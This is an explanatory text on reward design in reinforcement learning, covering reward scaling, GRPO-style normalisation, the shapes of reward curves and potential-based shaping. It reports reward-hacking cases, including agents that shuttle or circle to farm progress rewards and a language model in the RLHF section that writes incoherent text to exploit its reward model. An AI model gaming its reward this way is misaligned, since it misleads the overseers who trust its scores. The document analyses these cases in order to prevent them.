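This rule allows nine possible rewards, from −1.1 to 1.1, so the language model could choose which events to reward without choosing amounts. Like the guidewire's fixed reward for getting closer, the rule discards the size of each improvement. Discarding the size is safer here because the agent always walks 0.2 metres at a time.

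The sign rule limits each step's reward but not the total. With the discount factor that Li and colleagues used, a dense reward collected on every step can still outweigh the reward for success, as the staying-alive bonus did in the corridor. Early in the search for diamonds, their agent learned to move back and forth to collect a reward for movement, and the language model rewrote the function to favour unvisited places. Li and colleagues didn't test the rule separately, so its contribution to the system's results is unclear.

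Rescaling only some rewards can also speed up learning. In *Direct Shape Optimization Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Viquerat, Rabault and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to design wing-like shapes with a high ratio of lift to drag. A cylinder scored 0, and the lowest possible reward was −5, which failed simulations also received. When they doubled positive rewards and left negative ones alone, the agent reached its plateau after about 1,500 shapes instead of 3,000.

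Each episode consisted of a single shape, so a better shape still earned more than a worse one. In a longer episode, the same change could reward the agent for stepping back and forth, because the penalties would no longer cancel the gains. Viquerat and colleagues don't report a run with all rewards doubled, so it is unclear whether the agent benefited from larger rewards in general or from the sharper contrast between good and bad shapes.

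Compression keeps more information than clipping, but it still changes the task if the designer applies it to individual rewards. With the logarithm, ten rewards of 1 add up to 6.93 and a single reward of 1,000 becomes 6.91, so the agent should prefer the ten small ones. Pohlen and colleagues at DeepMind avoided this in 2018 by compressing the value estimates instead. Their network predicts h(return), where h is the square-root function in the table plus a small multiple of the original number. To form a new target, the program undoes the compression, adds the new reward, and compresses again:

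target = h(r + γh⁻¹(Q))

Here Q is the network's compressed estimate for the next state. If the game involves no chance, compression preserves the ranking of actions, because h always increases. If it does involve chance, the ranking may change, because the network learns the average of the compressed returns. Suppose one action earns 100 for certain, and another earns 1,000 or nothing with equal probability. The second is worth five times as much on average, but with logarithmic compression it scores 3.5 and the first scores 4.6. The square root compresses large returns less, and the second action still scores higher.

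### Scales that move during training

A designer seldom knows in advance how large the returns will be, so many implementations estimate the scale during training. PPO implementations often keep a running discounted sum of rewards, Gₜ = γGₜ₋₁ + rₜ, and divide each new reward by the standard deviation of G so far.

Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of returns over recent episodes makes the scaled reward drift. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. When 1% of episodes succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the scaled reward for success is about 10. When half succeed, it is 2, and when 99% succeed, it is about 10 again. The task has not changed, but the network's earlier predictions are now wrong. Averaging over the whole of training slows the drift, but the scale is then outdated.

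*Auto MC-Reward* uses a faster-moving scale. It divides rewards by a running average of the absolute returns that gives the latest batch a weight of 0.7. If that average is 10 and the next batch averages 20, the divisor rises to 17. The divisor never falls below 1, so the scaling never magnifies rewards.

Dividing all reward terms by the same number preserves their relative weights at any given moment, but dividing each term by its own running measure of variation changes those weights during training. If a robot arm's energy use varies by 50 joules between attempts early in training and by only 5 later, the penalty per joule becomes ten times larger, and the reward for finishing the task may no longer outweigh the total penalty. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bahrpeyma warns that normalising even the combined reward can shift the balance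 between the task reward and the shaping term. This could happen, for example, if the agent learns from stored experience in which the program scaled old shaping rewards and recent successes by different amounts. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two components separately.

The choice of statistic matters too. Schaul and colleagues show that the standard deviation of rewards ignores added constants and the discount factor, while the standard deviation of returns ignores their order, so it treats a smooth sequence and an erratic one alike. They propose dividing the network's prediction errors by σ, where

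σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ) × mean(G²)

and γ counts as 0 on the last step of an episode. For a robot that walks straight through the corridor, σ is about 0.41. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the standard deviation of rewards at 0.3, but it raises σ to about 2.1, which reflects the much larger returns that the network now has to predict. Because the method scales errors, the rewards and predictions keep their original units.

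PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, also leaves the rewards alone. It trains the network on normalised targets, (Y − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets Y. To recover a prediction in the original units, it multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ. Updating μ and σ would normally change every prediction at once, so PopArt adjusts the final layer to compensate:

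w_new = (σ/σ_new)w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

For example, suppose the network predicts a return of 2 while μ is 0 and σ is 1. Large rewards then raise μ to 50 and σ to 10. PopArt adjusts the network to output −4.8, so the predicted return is still 10 × (−4.8) + 50 = 2. Subtracting the mean is harmless here because PopArt adds it back. A few very large returns can still inflate σ, and errors in predicting small differences between returns then have little effect on the loss.

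Experiments with PopArt are some of the best evidence that reward scale alone can decide whether an agent learns. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games at once. With unclipped rewards, the median score was 101% of human performance with PopArt and close to 0% without it. With clipped rewards, the median was 110% with PopArt and about 60% without it. Another test, with separate but unnormalised value predictions for each game, confirmed that the gain came from the rescaling. Compression has since proved a strong alternative. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Pohlen and colleagues' compression method did significantly better than PopArt on Atari, and it has been used in several large agents.

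Newer algorithms such as DreamerV3, an agent that learns by imagining future events, combine these ideas. DreamerV3 divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so a few extreme returns have little effect. The divisor is never less than 1, which avoids magnifying noise when the agent has found almost no reward. This scaling lets DreamerV3 use the same entropy weight on very different tasks. In the version published in 2025, the network assigns probabilities to a wide range of possible returns and averages those returns in their original units, which avoids the error with gambles.

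### Comparing answers to the same question

Language-model training often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no running scale. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The advantage Aᵢ sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer i. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the advantage. Subtracting the mean is also safe, because each answer has a single total and every total shifts by the same amount.

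But the formula also discards the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and so do rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. This is how a difference of 0.01 could push the slide-making model towards endless reviews. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so prompts whose answers get almost the same reward produce the least reliable updates.

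GOPO, a variant described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), goes further and keeps only the ranking of the answers. The rationale is that learned reward models train on comparisons between pairs of answers, so the order of their scores is meaningful but the size of the gaps may not be. Keeping only the ranking makes sense for judging summaries, but it would discard useful information if the reward were the share of software tests passed.

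### Adding rewards before or after normalising

Designers often reward a language model for several things, such as being correct, following a format and keeping answers short. They usually add these rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each is graded on two pass-or-fail tests. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer passes both tests.

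Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ(rᵢₖ − meanₖ)/stdₖ

Passing both tests now gives advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

With equal weights, GDPO can't distinguish between three answers that each pass exactly one of two tests, although Liu and colleagues say it can. An answer that passes one test fails the other, so its two normalised rewards cancel. With three or more tests, GDPO can separate answers that have the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two answers in a group with the same weighted total.

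Whether this is a fault depends on the weights. If they express what the designer wants, two answers with the same total are equally good and should receive the same advantage. GDPO in effect replaces the designer's weights with ones that change from prompt to prompt. If only one answer in 16 passes a test, it gets an advantage of 3.75 for passing. If 15 pass, each gets 0.25 and the one that fails gets −3.75. GDPO therefore weights unusual results within the group most heavily.

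GDPO usually did better than GRPO in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, scoring correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a model twice the size, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in formatting.

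In the same paper, GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its answers had the right format. A likely explanation is that the division magnifies format differences when all the answers in a group are equally correct. Without it, correctness differences of up to 6 can outweigh a format difference of 1.

A second experiment used one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). On the AIME competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so unequal units can't explain the difference. Before this training, the model had scored 29.8% but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. GDPO thus made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, but it didn't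 improve the model's AIME score.

In a seven-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learned to keep answers short first, almost regardless of the weight. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

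*SAW* (2026) varies the reward weights during training, because some rewards level off while others are still improving. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses GDPO partly because GRPO can magnify small differences in total reward when the rewards conflict. If one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and another scores 0 and 0.98, their totals differ by only 0.02, but GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71.

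Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) note in *CorrGRPO* that the reward with the largest scale can determine GRPO's divisor almost by itself. In their example, two small rewards rise and fall together while a third, barely related to them, accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO adds the rewards in their original units, then divides by a number that depends only on how strongly they correlate. Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on programming tasks with seven rewards. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks.

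| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO was about level with GRPO at three of the four sizes, so its gains over GRPO in the original experiments don't carry over to every set of rewards. CorrGRPO did best at every size, but it loses one of GRPO's main conveniences, which is that the designer doesn't have to match the learning rate to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes CorrGRPO's advantages ten times larger but leaves GRPO's unchanged.

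## What shape should the reward curve have?

The shape of a reward, or how it changes with distance from the target, determines where along the way the agent gets useful feedback. The usual advice is to make it smooth. In *Maximum recommended reward*, evo11x asked users of the RLlib library how large a reward should be, and one replied that the best rewards are often "smooth and differentiable" and never change too steeply. Learning seemed to improve after evo11x reduced the jumps in reward between steps, but evo11x had also changed the network.

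### Six common curves

Suppose a robot arm has to bring its gripper to a target d metres away. The table gives the reward at four distances under six common curves. The slope, in brackets, is the extra reward per metre for moving slightly closer.

| Curve | Reward | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.01 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −d | −1 (1) | −0.5 (1) | −0.25 (1) | −0.01 (1) |
| Quadratic | −d² | −1 (2) | −0.25 (1) | −0.06 (0.5) | −0.0001 (0.02) |
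| Gaussian | exp(−(d/0.25)²) | 0.0000001 (0.000004) | 0.018 (0.29) | 0.37 (2.9) | 0.998 (0.32) |
| 1 minus tanh | 1 − tanh(d/0.25) | 0.0007 (0.005) | 0.036 (0.28) | 0.24 (1.7) | 0.96 (4.0) |
| Logarithmic | −ln(d + 0.01) | −0.01 (0.99) | 0.67 (2.0) | 1.35 (3.8) | 3.9 (50) |
| Tolerance | 1 if d ≤ 0.05, otherwise 0.1^((d − 0.05)²) | 0.13 (0.55) | 0.63 (1.3) | 0.91 (0.84) | 1 (0) |

The last row uses the tolerance function from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks (Doron, Trochim and colleagues, 2020). The designer picks a range that earns the full reward and a margin over which the reward falls. By default, the reward follows a Gaussian curve down to 0.1 at the margin's outer edge, according to *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, ManiSkill's adaptation of the function for another simulator. The table uses a range of 5 centimetres and a margin of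 1 metre. With a margin of zero, the reward is sparse.

If reaching the target ends the episode, any reward curve that is positive near the target, like the closeness reward in the corridor, needs a large finishing bonus to keep the agent from stalling.

### Reach and precision

With a Gaussian of width 0.25 m, the reward 1 m from the target is about one ten-millionth. Moving 0.1 m closer raises it to about two millionths. Even a tiny energy penalty, or a small error in the value network, is much larger than that increase, so the agent has no usable signal there. Multiplying the reward by a million wouldn't help, because the reward near the target would grow by the same factor.

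The effect of a given width depends on the formula. Wallin and colleagues write their Gaussians for the forestry crane as exp(−0.5(d/σ)²), where d is the distance and σ is the width. With a width of 0.25 m, this gives about 0.0003 at 1 m, some 3,000 times as much as exp(−(d/σ)²) does. A designer who copies a width from another paper should check which formula it belongs to.

*MimicX* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to copy movements from video, derives the best width for a given error. The reward exp(−E/σ²), where E is the squared error, responds most strongly to a small change in E when σ² = E, so the width σ should equal the agent's current error. At an error of 1 m, a Gaussian of width 1 m has a slope of 0.74 per metre. At an error of 1 cm, its slope falls to 0.02 per metre, while a Gaussian of width 1 cm has a slope of 74 per metre. The error shrinks as the agent learns, so no single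 width is best throughout training.

But the width need not be exact. *Stabilising viscous extensional flows using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent to keep a drop near the point where a flow stands still, and varied only how sharply the reward peaked. The results were very similar for peakedness values between 0.5 and 1.5. At 0.01, the reward barely distinguished good actions from bad ones, and at 10, it made all bad actions look equally bad, which hindered exploration.

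Designers often add a broad curve to a narrow one. *HOFLON* (2025), which controls a paper-making process, uses −e + exp(−e/0.01), where e is the sum of three squared errors. The first term guides the agent when the errors are large, and the second rewards precision when they are small. *HuMBLE* (2026) combines an exponential curve with a quadratic penalty for large errors to train a walking robot.

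Another approach is to narrow the curve during training. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) reduces the width linearly, so that a humanoid robot first learns the rough movement and then refines it. But a fixed narrow curve did better in a simple test in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), where agents learned to control the shape of a plasma, the hot gas inside a fusion device. The fixed curve left about half as much error as one that narrowed gradually (0.238 against 0.450), though results with the gradual version varied widely. The researchers suspect that the changing reward made learning harder. The agent was also still learning from stored experience that carried the old rewards.

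*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a later plasma controller that uses a fixed reward curve, which gives 1 at the target and 0.1 at an error of 8 centimetres. The formula is 2/(1 + 19^(d/8)), where d is the error in centimetres. This is the "1 minus tanh" curve written another way. Training episodes end if the error exceeds 16 centimetres, where the reward would be about 0.006, so the agent spends no time on the flattest part of the curve.

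A designer can also start with a large target and shrink it as the agent improves. *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity* (2020) trained a simulated human arm to reach for targets using only a constant penalty per step, which doesn't vary with the arm's distance from the target. The target started 60 centimetres wide, and the program adjusted its size according to the arm's recent success rate, because setting a schedule in advance had proved very difficult.

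The curve also affects which errors the agent corrects first. *DTC* (2023) trains a legged robot to follow a planned path for its body. Early in training, the robot's errors are largest towards the end of the path, and an exponential reward is almost flat for large errors. The robot therefore improves the beginning first, then the middle, then the end. According to *DTC*, a linear penalty would improve the whole path at once.

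### Trouble at the target

Quadratic and Gaussian curves are flat at the target, so small errors barely reduce the reward. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) found this problem in a simulated humanoid that earned exp(−v²/0.25) for standing still, where v is its speed in metres per second. Drifting at 0.2 m/s still earned 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, and the trained robot crept forward whenever it was supposed to stand.

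Bora proves that under a Gaussian reward, any advantage from drifting that grows in proportion to speed moves the best speed away from zero, however small the advantage. If drifting makes balancing easier, and this is worth 0.5 points per m/s at low speeds, the robot's best speed is about 0.06 m/s. Subtracting a penalty of λ|v| makes standing still the better choice if λ exceeds 0.5. Bora used a λ of 1.5, which cut the measured drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. Adding a quadratic penalty to the Gaussian would not have removed the drift completely, because both curves have zero slope at zero speed.

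The absolute value works because it has a sharp point at the target, which the usual advice would smooth away, but the sharp point can also cause problems. In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) report that absolute-value rewards reduce the persistent errors that quadratic ones leave, but tend to cause abrupt changes in the system. They kept the quadratic reward and added a term for accumulated error, which reduced the persistent error in simulated cruise control and lane changing without causing large spikes.

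In some tasks the choice of curve hardly matters. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) compared −|x|, −x² and −tanh(x²) for damping the sideways oscillations of a particle beam. Agents trained with each reward beat the conventional controller, and the best agent used −x². The comparison was fair because all the agents were judged by how fast the oscillation died away.

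### Does smoothness itself help?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use only the numerical value of the reward and never differentiate it. PPO, for example, tries actions, adds up the rewards that follow, and makes actions that did better than expected more likely. Smooth rewards can therefore help only indirectly, by making sampled returns less noisy and by making the value function easier for a network to fit.

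A toy task from Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, can illustrate the noise in the estimated slope. The agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1, and receives a reward of 1 if a is close to 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose "close" means within 0.05, and the agent's choices scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent then succeeds about once in 108 attempts. Its average reward still rises smoothly as its choices shift towards 0.5, because the scatter blurs the edges of the target. But it takes about 110 attempts to estimate the slope of that average with a typical error no larger than the slope itself. If the reward is −|a − 0.5| and the program subtracts the average reward, two attempts are enough.

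Most of that difference comes from density rather than smoothness. Suppose the reward is a staircase that drops by 0.01 for every 0.01 of distance. It has dozens of jumps, but the agent's choices scatter across many stairs, so the agent should learn almost as fast as with the straight line. By this reasoning, jumps do most harm when the flat stretches between them are wide compared with the range the agent explores.

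A steep curve can amplify noise. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reward depends on the probability that a second network, which is still learning, assigns to the right answer. Of several curves tested on a digit-recognition task, a linear function of the probability worked best and a logarithm was among the worst. If an unreliable estimate moves from 0.01 to 0.02, the linear reward changes by 0.01 but the logarithm changes by 0.69.

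A smooth reward also doesn't guarantee a smooth value function. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) shows that a reward for reaching a goal can make the value function jump even if the agent's movements are continuous. An agent that advances at most 1 metre per step needs three steps from 3 metres away but four from 3.01 metres, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the value drops by 1% between those points. A smooth reward based on straight-line distance doesn't always prevent such jumps, because it ignores walls, as in the U-shaped corridor.

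Smoothness more directly affects algorithms such as Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). DDPG trains one network, the critic, to predict the return from each action, then follows the slope of that prediction to adjust the policy toward actions with higher predicted returns. If the reward has jumps, the critic's predictions can vary irregularly from one action to the next, and their slopes can point the policy in the wrong direction. Na and Lee's alternative, Soft DDPG, averages the critic's predictions over randomly altered actions and never uses their slopes.

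Na and Lee's experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, comes close to testing smoothness. The usual reward is the runner's speed minus a small penalty for effort. They replaced it with 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 points per step, depending on the speed range. Over five runs, DDPG averaged 1,599 and Soft DDPG 1,698, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

DDPG therefore performed reasonably well despite the jumps. Speeds up to 3 m/s earned at most 1 point, so the agent must have run faster than that for at least roughly 30% of the standard 1,000 steps. With the usual reward, DDPG scored 4,276, so it averaged at least 4.3 m/s. A steady 4.3 m/s would have earned 2,000 under the stepped reward, so the jumps probably slowed the agent somewhat. In several of the other environments, Na and Lee replaced continuous rewards with milestones, which made the rewards sparser as well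 as less smooth. Soft DDPG outscored DDPG in most of these, but on a simulated humanoid it scored 144 to DDPG's 580.

The reward must be smooth when a program learns by differentiating through a simulator. The program calculates how each action changes the next state and how that state changes the reward, then adjusts the policy to increase the reward. A stepped reward has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so it gives no direction for adjusting the policy. *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (2017) therefore replaces the step with a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−αh)), where h is how far the agent is past the threshold. A larger α brings the curve closer to the original step but also flattens it away from the threshold.

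Few experiments vary smoothness alone. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides test environments for changing one difficulty at a time. Its ten main difficulties include the delay and density of rewards, but not smoothness. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) compared Gaussian rewards with plain negative distance for a robot pushing a box. In one case, a method failed with plain distance and did best with Gaussians of width 0.1 or 0.2. The researchers attributed this to the missing information about the planned path, so the shape of the curve may not have been responsible. A reward that researchers computed specifically for fast learning turned out to be jagged, which is some evidence against the advice to make rewards smooth.

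### Smooth rewards and smooth movement

Robot designers also use "smooth" to describe the robot's movements, not just the reward curve. *MoViC* (2026) uses exponential curves to reward a humanoid for matching a reference movement, and separately subtracts 0.3 times the squared change in its actions between steps. If one component of the action flips from −1 to 1, the robot loses 1.2 points, more than the 0.5 it can earn for keeping its torso in the right place. *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a similar penalty to keep the robot's low-level motor control stable.

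A reward curve can be smooth without the robot's behaviour being smooth, and vice versa. For example, a robot that shakes its joints while following a target closely can still collect a high reward from a smooth curve. Designers can also encourage steady behaviour without changing the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this by training the policy to respond similarly to similar states.

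A third practice is to smooth rewards over time. *DreamSmooth* (2023) spreads each reward over neighbouring steps, because agents that learn a model of their environment struggle to predict a reward that appears at a single moment. In *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025), smoothing improved performance on some tasks but reduced it on the hardest, where it led the agent towards states with negative rewards.

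### Curves that level off for language models

A reward for a language model can be unbounded too. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trained models to predict how long transport disruptions last. Using the negative error as the reward risked unstable training, because some errors are very large. The paper also tried a reward of 1 for any error below a tolerance δ, and a graded version, 1 − (error/δ)^α, with a minimum of zero.

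Suppose GRPO samples four predictions for the same disruption, and they are wrong by 5, 10, 15 and 500 minutes. If the reward is the negative error, their advantages are 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and −1.50, so the first three are almost indistinguishable. With the graded reward (a tolerance of 20 minutes and α = 1), the advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16.

A reward can also become less trustworthy as it rises. In training from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores the language model's new answers. At very high scores, the language model is often exploiting mistakes in the reward model rather than writing better answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, therefore recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR),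 uses

reward = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

where r is the score of the new answer and r_ref is the score of an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. Raising the score from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

Fu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared several versions of the reward. The table shows some of the results after one pass through the training data. For the win rate, another language model judged each trained model's answers against those of the model before reinforcement learning, and the rate is adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

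| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the raw score as the reward, the model learned to write long or incoherent answers full of words that the reward model scored highly. One answer about a slide presentation on aerospace chips was a string of technical and poetic phrases with almost no meaning.

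The results support limiting the reward, but a limit alone isn't enough. The clipped reward was always bounded and still failed completely, probably because its bounds rose with the average score. Rescaling the reward linearly between its minimum and maximum worked almost as well as PAR, which weakens the case for a curve that levels off. But its win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while PAR's stayed high.

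Fu and colleagues tested a steeper version of PAR's curve, shifted three points to the right. At the start of training, its slope was about 1/675 of PAR's, so small improvements barely changed the reward, as for a robot on the far tail of a Gaussian. The model learned more slowly at first and hacked the reward later. Above about 0.8, which corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, PAR's preference estimates no longer matched the judge's verdicts well.

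The PAR paper attributes much of the method's benefit to the critic, which learns more easily when returns vary less, and proves that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, this bound is a million, too loose to explain the result. A simpler argument is that PAR gives a single reward between 0 and 1, at the end of the answer, and the variance of that reward can't exceed 0.25.

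In a later revision, Fu and colleagues tested PAR on four models with a different dataset. Under PPO, the win rates of Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed with raw scores but not with PAR, while Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. Llama3.1-8B ended with a win rate of about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better without PAR (84% against 81%). The smaller benefit matters because GRPO and its variants are now standard in language-model training (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026).

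GRPO may also undo the levelling off. Suppose four answers score 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 points above the reference. PAR compresses their rewards into the range from 0.993 to 0.998, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which spreads them out again. The best answer gets an advantage of 0.96, compared with 1.16 for raw scores, so training still pushes the model strongly toward higher scores in the range where the reward model is least reliable.

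Even under PPO, PAR barely improved the best model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less. Fu and colleagues tested PAR only on dialogue and did not determine how quickly the curve should rise and level off.

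## Which intermediate rewards leave the goal unchanged?

A progress reward can teach the wrong behaviour even if its curve is smooth. The best-known case is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which describes an agent trained first to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The agent sensed the bicycle's lean and the angle of the handlebars, and chose how hard to turn them and how far to shift its weight. It learned to balance with only a penalty for falling over as feedback. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

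Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and receiving no penalty on the rest. Their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), places the circles around the starting point, though some retellings place them around the goal. DeepMind (2020) describes the same fault in a boat-racing game, where a reward for hitting green blocks along the track led the agent to go in circles.

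The corridor robot shuttled back and forth for the same reason when steps back carried no penalty. With +1 for each step forward, shuttling between cells 4 and 5 earns about 50, while walking from cell 4 to the goal earns about 6.8, including the task's own reward.

### The theorem and its proof

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a family of shaping terms that can't cause this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

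F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was, even if the potentials are badly wrong.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After n steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

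γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer removes the term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

The same sum applies from any later state, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), and the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that this reduction is the same under every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. A policy that earns 0.1 less than the best one without shaping also earns 0.1 less with it.

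Suppose the potential Φ in the corridor is minus the distance to cell 10, so Φ is −6 in cell 4 and −5 in cell 5. Stepping from 4 to 5 earns 0.99 × (−5) + 6 = 1.05, and stepping back earns 0.99 × (−6) + 5 = −0.94. The table gives the discounted totals for a robot that starts in cell 4.

| Behaviour | +1 per step forward | Potential-based shaping | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to cell 10 | 5.85 | 6 | 0.95 |
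| Shuttle between cells 4 and 5 forever | 50.25 | 6 | 0 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Walk to cell 0 and stay there | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every behaviour collects 6 from potential-based shaping, so the task reward alone decides between them.

The shaping rewards around a loop sum to exactly zero only without discounting, though people often summarise the theorem without this condition. Here, one loop from cell 4 to cell 5 and back earns 1.05 − 0.99 × 0.94, or about 0.12. The robot is then back in cell 4 with shaping rewards worth 6 still to come, but the two-step delay has reduced their value to 5.88. The loop has only brought forward 0.12 of the 6 that the robot would have collected anyway.

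### Is any other form safe?

Designers often leave out the γ and reward the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the potential-based term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). In the corridor, the extra term is a penalty of 0.01 per step for each cell of distance from cell 10, a weak version of the negative-distance reward. It does no harm there, because the task also requires the robot to reach cell 10. But suppose the episode never ended and the only task reward were 0.05 for every step spent in cell 0. The extra penalty in that cell would be 0.1 per step, so the robot would do best to leave cell 0 and give up the task reward.

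Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping term isn't potential-based, it changes the best policy for some combination of environment and task reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the result this way, and the course notes *Inverse RL* make explicit the assumption that the environment's transitions can be anything. Such a term may still leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's own environment.

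A penalty of 1 for every step left, for example, isn't potential-based. It is safe in the corridor because the best policy never steps left. If the goal were at the left end and the robot started at the right, the penalties would add up to about 9.6 and the reward for reaching the goal would be worth only 0.91, so the robot would do better to stay away. The designer therefore has to know which way the robot should go to use this penalty safely, which isn't necessary with a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

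### What happens when the episode ends

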